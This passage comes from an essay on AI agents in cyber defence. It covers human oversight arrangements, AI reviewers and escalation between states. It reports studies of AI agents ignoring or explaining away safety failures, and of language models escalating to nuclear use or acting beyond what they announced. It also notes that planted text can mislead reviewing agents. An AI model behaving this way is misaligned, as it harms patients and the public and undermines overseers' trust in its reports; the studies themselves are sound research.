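Isolating the records server is harder to judge. Doing so immediately would prevent 22.5 units of harm during the wait, 10 more than cutting the session, so at 90% certainty the expected gain is 9 units. Fifteen minutes without records causes 3.75 units of harm at the average rate of 15 per hour. On these figures, the agent should isolate the server without waiting.

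But 15 units per hour is an average. If a surgical team is using the records, the harm from isolation could be far higher, and above 36 units per hour isolation does more harm than it prevents. Waiting for the senior doctor's approval is worthwhile mainly because the doctor may know about the operation when the agent does not. The case for waiting would be weaker if the agent had access to a reliable operating theatre schedule.

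The speed of the attack is hardly a reason to disable the foreign server. In those 15 minutes, disabling it would prevent only 1.25 more units of harm than isolation would, while causing 60 units of harm to the pharmacy and its customers. A countermeasure is even less urgent, since attribution usually takes weeks.

Some defences inside a network already run too fast for people to approve each decision. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes Tutelage, a US military tool that inspected three million packets (small units of network traffic) per second on an unclassified system to block attacks. People can only decide beforehand what the tool may block and check its decisions afterwards.

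### Four ways to keep a person involved

Under *approval of each action*, the agent proposes a response and waits for an engineer to approve it. This gives the engineer the most control, and it suits actions that delete something or affect systems outside the network. It fails if the engineer is asleep or busy, and an attacker can exploit this by striking at night or by setting off many false alarms first.

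With a *veto window*, the agent acts by default instead of waiting for approval. It announces that it will isolate the server in two minutes unless somebody objects. An alert engineer can then stop a mistake without having to approve every correct decision. But if nobody is watching, the agent is fully autonomous and the window only delays it by two minutes. Two minutes may also be too short for the engineer to find out whether anybody is in surgery.

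Under *pre-authorisation with limits and expiry*, which the hospital's ladder uses for ten-minute blocks, silence instead ends the block unless a rule renews it. That protects the contractor if the agent is wrong, but helps the attacker if nobody is there to renew the block. People who write the rule in advance also have time to consult doctors and lawyers, unlike an engineer called during an attack, but they cannot foresee every case.

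With *later review*, a person examines the agent's actions afterwards. This can't prevent the first mistake, but it can reveal a repeated one, such as cutting off the same contractor every Tuesday. It works only if somebody has the power to change the rules and the logs record the information the agent had at the time. The US directive on cyber operations, for example, required a report after an Emergency Cyber Action.

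A hospital can combine several kinds of human oversight. It might pre-authorise brief blocks, require approval before the agent isolates a system during the day, give staff a window to veto isolation at night when no operation is scheduled, and review all of the agent's actions each week.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

All four arrangements assume that the person pays attention and is willing to disagree with the machine. But people who see too many warnings tend to ignore them, which is called *alert fatigue*. In published studies of hospital prescribing software, doctors overrode from about half to nearly all of the warnings about drug interactions. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

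The workload alone can make careful review impossible. The detector in the hospital example raised about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 were real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours. After the second check, only about 19 alarms remain, and an engineer could review those in just over an hour and a half. The engineer would also have much more reason to take each alarm seriously, because half of them would be real.

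*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to flag a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their instruments contradicted it. In later experiments, working in pairs did not reduce these errors.

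Trained soldiers have made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have less training and less at stake than an engineer in a hospital. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon panel found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. The crews could have refused to fire, but they had very little time and no strong reason to doubt the system.

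Other evidence is more encouraging about human review. The university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study rejected almost a third of the actions their AI assistant recommended. They had local knowledge and enough time on each case to use it. An AISI report on an incident in its own testing also found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage, according to *Cyber roundup* from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

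Human approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and the reviewer has time and independent evidence. Each request should include what the agent could not confirm and who would lose access, because a reviewer shown only a confident summary and an "approve" button is more likely to defer to the agent, a tendency called automation bias. The hospital can also occasionally send its engineers false requests to test whether they refuse them.

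### Can a second AI stand in for the reviewer?

A second AI agent can answer within seconds at any hour, but the evidence on whether agents check each other's work properly is mixed at best.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

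The teams mostly made worse choices than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance on one task did not predict its performance on the other.

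The researchers read the agents' transcripts, with the help of another model, to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the news task.

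Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve, and to put one agent in charge of safety with the power to change any part of the program.

These agents were writing software, not approving responses to an attack, and all were versions of Claude. A reviewer whose only job is to block dangerous actions might do better. But the same failure could happen in the hospital. If one agent checks that each account lock is technically justified and another checks that the correct account is on the list, together they could lock out an entire ward because neither is responsible for whether nurses can still work. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that one reviewer should be responsible for the total disruption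 and have the power to refuse.

Even then, Tsegai and colleagues found that two agents built on the same model may share blind spots. A second AI is most useful for filtering alarms before a person sees them, for example by cutting 1,010 alarms to 19. It could also refuse an action when no person is available. Letting it approve severe actions is riskier, since one piece of planted text might mislead both agents.

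### The case for removing approval

The TechRadar opinion piece *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* states the industry's view in its title. Much of it is about agents that find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, which seldom requires a decision within seconds. The case for removing human approval is stronger for attacks in progress.

In late 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that criminals were using to steal customers' card numbers. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off, according to a 2014 investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek. Deleting it therefore required a human decision. Staff saw the alerts but did not act on them in time, and the thieves took 40 million card numbers over about two weeks.

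A short pre-authorised block would not have protected Target either, because it would have expired while staff ignored it. A hospital could therefore let some mild measures, such as quarantining a file that no clinical system uses, last until somebody reviews them. The best reply to the vendors is that some automatic deletions have been disasters too, such as McAfee's removal of a Windows file in 2010. Both cases support letting an agent act quickly where the action is easy to undo, but not removing approval from everything. Some vendors offer this choice themselves, including Darktrace, a British security company that lets customers decide whether its product responds by itself or waits for a person to confirm.

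### Chismon's objection

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. His first reason, as Martin reports, is that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as the malware contacting its owner. Defenders often get no such signal. If the hospital's agent blocks a session and nothing follows, it may have stopped an attack or interrupted a backup.

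The second reason is that defenders experiment on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He notes that board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems, except that they could confront the defenders.

He suggests judging an automated action by five properties: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to the hospital, they might look like this:

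| Property | Cut the session for ten minutes | Isolate the records server | Disable the foreign server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One connection | Every ward | Every customer on the server |
| Impact | Delayed work | Doctors lose access to records | Customers lose their services |
| Criticality | Usually low | High | Unknown to the hospital |
| Predictability | High | Fair, if the hospital has practised | Low |
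| Reversibility | Automatic | Good, except for harm to patients | Outside the hospital's control |

The table also provides the best reply to Chismon. If a ten-minute block scores well on all five properties, there seems to be little reason for a person to weigh each block separately. A manager can weigh the whole class of actions in advance and answer for that decision. Some defensive actions also have a reasonably clear test of success, such as whether the session has closed and the ward can still open its records. Waiting is also a decision, and a board may have to answer for it if the attacker encrypts everything in the meantime.

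Chismon's own agency is pursuing automated response. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC in which automating mitigation and response is one of three ways AI can help defenders, and Cyber Shield is meant to respond to attacks at machine speed. Chismon does not oppose this, but he advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and not to put off ordinary security work while they wait for agents that can defend them. He considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved research problem, and the published tests of defensive agents do not show that it has been solved for severe actions.

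### Trust, governance and legislatures

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to make them reliable, trust them appropriately and govern them. They argue these problems reinforce each other. For example, an operator may distrust an agent that cannot explain itself, and a government will struggle to write rules for software whose failures nobody understands. Attackers largely avoid these problems, since one person can release an attacking agent, while a defender has to connect an agent to existing systems, test it and get several departments to agree.

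The Army researchers drew on the literature and three months of weekly expert discussions, so they identify problems without measuring them. The strongest reply to their argument is that a defender who waits for technology, trust and governance to improve together may wait for years while attackers adopt the same tools. The researchers share that worry and don't recommend waiting. Giving an agent a narrow permission could also help shorten the wait. If the agent makes 10,000 ten-minute blocks and engineers review the mistakes, the hospital gains a record on which to base its trust, though that record would be little help in deciding whether the agent should isolate a server.

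Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is concerned with who authorises a state's agents. Autonomous defence inside a government's own network hardly affects legislatures, because most constitutions already let the executive repel sudden attacks. An agent that can do substantial harm outside that network is a problem because, once the government has deployed it, there is no time to consult legislators about a particular operation.

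US law gives the military 48 hours to notify congressional committees of certain cyber operations that carry a substantial risk of retaliation, detection or side effects, but Deeks points out that a confrontation could become much worse in that time. Legislators may also not understand the technology well enough to ask the right questions. Unlike a conventional war, a cyber operation has no battlefield where journalists can find out what happened. Within the government, power may shift from foreign and justice ministries to the military, which understands the tools.

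One reply is that autonomy removes little of the power legislatures still had. Governments already respond to imminent threats without asking legislatures, and US administrations have claimed that most uses of force need no prior approval from Congress. Deeks accepts both points. Software may even help with oversight, since legislators could examine its rules before anyone uses it, and Deeks notes that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a person.

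Deeks therefore wants legislatures to set limits in advance, much as a hospital's managers would with pre-authorisation. A 2018 US law similarly allows the military to respond to a sustained campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, once the president and defence secretary determine that one of them is conducting it. An agent that cannot identify the attacker would have trouble relying on that permission. Naming four countries might also tempt another country to disguise its attacks as theirs.

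Setting limits in advance also requires legislators to know what they are limiting. NSPM-13 is the classified memorandum that governs how the United States approves offensive cyber operations. Congress struggled for months to see it, and the White House gave members access only in 2020, about a year and a half after the policy took effect.

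## Could automated defence worsen a conflict between states?

Two countries' agents could exchange many responses before any general or legislator hears about the first. The danger depends on whether each response is stronger or weaker than the last, and on how much of its effect reaches the other country.

### Kahn's ladder and why cyber operations fit it badly

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described conflict escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a mostly verbal crisis to all-out nuclear war. His ladder describes a whole confrontation between states, unlike a response ladder, which lists what one defender may do. Both sides recognise a threshold between some rungs, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. A government that can see these thresholds can increase pressure a little and leave its opponent a chance to stop.

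Scholars have several reasons to doubt that cyber operations fit an escalation ladder. Their effects are hard to predict. Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Governments also disagree about the thresholds. For example, France and Britain differ even on whether briefly shutting down a foreign server is unlawful.

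Defence can also look like preparation for attack. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), the political scientist Ben Buchanan pointed out that states break into each other's networks partly to learn what attacks are coming. A government that finds such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is spying or sabotage.

Even open disruption can leave a state's intentions unclear. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise held in July 2026, members of Congress defended US transport against an AI agent that played China during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. CSIS notes that American leaders would then have had to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. The exercise didn't test whether they would overreact, because the American side only chose what to defend.

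Some of these features may also discourage escalation. An operation with uncertain effects is a poor way to frighten an opponent, and a state usually has to get into a network long before it can do damage there. AI makes this delay less of a restraint, since the models in AISI's December test took over a hardened network in hours.

### How two agents could feed a conflict

Suppose one government runs the hospital and its agent, while another runs an agent that guards a foreign ministry. A criminal attacks the hospital through a ministry server that the ministry doesn't know is compromised.

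1. The hospital's agent scans the ministry's server to find out what is running on it.
2. The ministry's agent treats the scan as the start of an attack and blocks all traffic from the hospital's government.
3. The hospital's agent counts the block as a second hostile act and floods the server with traffic to slow it down.
4. The ministry's agent floods several of the hospital's servers in return.

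Automated defences could draw two states into a confrontation that neither government wanted, and each might conclude from its own logs that the other started it. Someone who wanted the two countries to quarrel could also provoke such a confrontation deliberately.

If each response is *r* times as intense as the last, then:

*intensity after n responses = starting intensity × rⁿ*

Intensity is an invented measure here, but it could stand for the number of machines affected. The table starts from an intensity of 1.

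| Each response compared with the last | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides respond at 1.2 times | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 38 |
| Both sides respond at 0.8 times | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One side at 1.2, the other at 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

A small difference in *r* decides whether a misunderstanding grows or dies out. One restrained side can be enough to make it die out, because the outcome depends on whether the product of the two sides' factors is below 1 (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

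An agent can also respond too strongly without anyone intending it. If each agent is set to match the other's moves exactly but overestimates them by 20%, *r* is again 1.2. To stop the growth, each would have to respond at less than about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of its estimate of the harm it suffered. The legal rule that a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury pushes *r* towards 1, but applying the rule depends on the same faulty estimate.

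The speed of an exchange determines whether people can interrupt it. At one response a minute, intensity grows sixfold in ten minutes. If officials take a day over each response, the same growth takes ten days, which gives them time to ask what the other side is doing.

The model leaves out a lot, including that real responses come in steps and that agents run out of things to block. More importantly, an agent that acts only on its own network has very little effect on the other side. If the hospital's agent cuts a session, the ministry loses one connection and has little to respond to. Blocking on a national scale, as Cyber Shield might do, is the exception because it could cut foreign companies off from their customers and look like an economic attack.

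### The flash crash of 2010

Programs in financial markets have already reacted to each other in a feedback loop. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast.

US regulators traced the fall largely to one investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The selling program was reacting partly to activity it had caused, much as the hospital's agent did when it counted the ministry's block as a new attack.

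The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, without anyone needing to understand the problem first. After the pause, the price steadied and began to recover. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares as well.

In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" that move too fast for human oversight, and recommend circuit breakers similar to trading halts. But a trading halt works because every order passes through an exchange that can stop them all. No one has that control over two countries' networks. If only one side pauses, the other can carry on, and a real attacker gains time.

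The market also recovered more easily than a computer network would. Low prices attract buyers, who push prices back up, but no similar process repairs a damaged network. Exchanges also reversed some of the harm by cancelling more than 20,000 of that day's trades, whereas a theft of medical records cannot be reversed.

Pauses can make things worse if people expect them. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. An agent that expected a pause might likewise use its strongest response before it began.

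### Past incidents and human wargames

States have mostly answered cyber operations mildly or not at all. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, mostly at a low level.

Well-known cases fit this pattern. The United States responded to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures with sanctions. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and US forces reportedly took the milder option of attacking Iranian military computers. In spring 2020, Israel accused Iran of attacking its water systems, and an attack widely attributed to Israel then disrupted an Iranian port. This exchange looks more like the feedback in the model, but it did not lead to open fighting at the time.

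This is good evidence about governments but much weaker evidence about agents. The record leaves out secret operations, and the decisions in it were made by people, often over days or weeks. Those people could ignore an intrusion, which sets *r* to zero. An agent with orders to answer every attack on an outside network would remove that option.

Wargames with human players gave similar results. Jacquelyn Schneider studied games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players generally held back cyber attacks until conventional fighting had begun. They also rarely responded to cyber attacks with military force.

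A later study by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gives more reason for concern. In games with 580 players, fear of a cyber weakness in their own nuclear command systems gave players no immediate reason to launch first, but it encouraged some of them to delegate or automate nuclear launch decisions. Players who could hack the other side's systems also became more aggressive. People may therefore show restraint during a crisis but still set up machines beforehand that make restraint harder.

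### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models play governments have given more worrying results. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a crisis. Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones in 2025.

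Simple changes can reduce escalation a lot. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the game with a small language model from Mistral. Making its output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think privately about ways to reduce risk before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. However, the conflict was still worse at the end of the game than at the start, and each condition had only ten runs.

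*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

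Three of Payne's findings bear on defensive agents:

- **Accidents.** The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. A faulty update that makes a defensive agent overreact would look equally deliberate from outside.
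- **Deadlines.** GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's 1,000-point scale was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a test without time pressure may make an agent look safer than it is.
- **Partners.** In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini quickly reached strategic nuclear threats. Testing an agent alone doesn't reveal how it will interact with another country's.

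*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of American graduate students in the same crisis exercises. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so some of the increase probably came from the exercises themselves. But the models also agreed with the students less often in the second round. The models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability even as their actions became harsher, so an agent's stated reasons are a poor measure of its restraint.

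Other studies found that the wording of the task has a large effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could win a game by destroying a defenceless opponent. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention civilians, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a launch in a realistic setting.

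Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 76 expert-written crises, each in several versions. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. When a model was asked the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. If a defensive agent were that inconsistent, engineers could learn little from watching it handle an incident once.

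*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes games in which two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being attacked while passive. Conflict broke out in 65% of games, almost always on the first move. The rate rose to 81% with three agents and fell to 42.5% when two agents could send each other messages.

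The designs differ in what they can reveal about an agent that only defends a network.

| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues; Elbaum and Panter | Whether settings and instructions make a model more restrained | What a model would do if it could only block, isolate and restore |
| Payne | How models react to deadlines, and to accidents that look deliberate | How likely a crisis is in the first place, since every game began with one |
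| Solopova and colleagues | Whether models drift away from human choices as a crisis continues | Whether the human choices were good ones |
| Touchent; Jensen and colleagues | How much a decision depends on wording or chance | Any feedback, because nobody replies to the model's choice |
| Chupilkin | Whether messages between agents reduce conflict | Gradual growth, because the only hostile move ends the game |

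None of these models had a network to defend, and most played or advised governments that had military options. A defensive agent confined to its own network has no comparable way to attack, however aggressive its underlying model. The experiments are more relevant to an agent allowed to act abroad, or to a model that advises officials on how to respond to an intrusion. In those cases, they are a good reason not to let a language model decide alone how strongly to respond.

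A more useful test would give two agents separate networks to defend, let some of their responses disrupt each other, and measure *r* directly.

### Which limits exist?

**Caps on repeated responses** do not require a treaty. Suppose the hospital's agent may never respond at more than twice the intensity of the first incident, while the ministry's agent always responds at 1.2 times the intensity of whatever it receives. The hospital's agent levels off at 2 times the original intensity and the ministry's at 2.4, so one country's cap limits both. This works only if the other side keeps responding to what it receives instead of following its own plan. Programmers already limit how often software may repeat an action, but no known agreement between states requires such a cap for defensive agents.

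**Automatic pauses** could stop an agent from acting outside its own network after, say, three exchanges with the same foreign system, and refer the decision to a person. The agent would keep its internal blocks in place, so the pause would not leave the hospital open to attack. A five-second pause was enough for a futures market, but officials would need hours to find out what had happened. Here too, a government could impose the rule on its own agents, but no international version exists.

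In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed on voluntary norms that make some targets **off limits**, and the General Assembly then endorsed them. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law or harm another country's cyber emergency response teams. Software could check a list of such targets if governments were willing to publish one, though the list would also help attackers.

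Compliance with the norms is doubtful. US agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. The norms also don't set a required level of human control for operations.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 2013 they agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used that channel in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

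The United States and China agreed to form a new channel for AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls steps like the new channel confidence-building measures, because they are voluntary and have no enforcement or verification.

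The channel would have to be fast. American and Chinese experts warned before the summit that a military cyber operation launched by an AI system could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Agents could send each other automatic notices, such as "this scan is defensive", and Chupilkin's results suggest that even non-binding messages can help. But in Payne's results, Claude often did more than it had announced once the stakes were high. A government could also use notices to understate what its agents were doing, so an agent should not lower its defences in response to one.

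The United States and China have no publicly known understanding on autonomous attacks against critical infrastructure. The closest is an understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

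Read literally, the first version would require a person to take part whenever a defensive agent blocked a connection to a military network. The second would let the agent block the connection on its own, and might also allow an autonomous attack on a power company if neither government considered it a major military action. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

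IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* summarises an article in which Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon call for new international norms on autonomous cyber agents. They argue that these agents are a new kind of threat, which existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed to address.

A ban on autonomous attacks against infrastructure would be hard to verify, because the victim could not tell from its logs whether a person had approved the attack. A ban on all attacks against hospitals and power grids, autonomous or not, would avoid that problem, though the victim would still have to prove which state was responsible.
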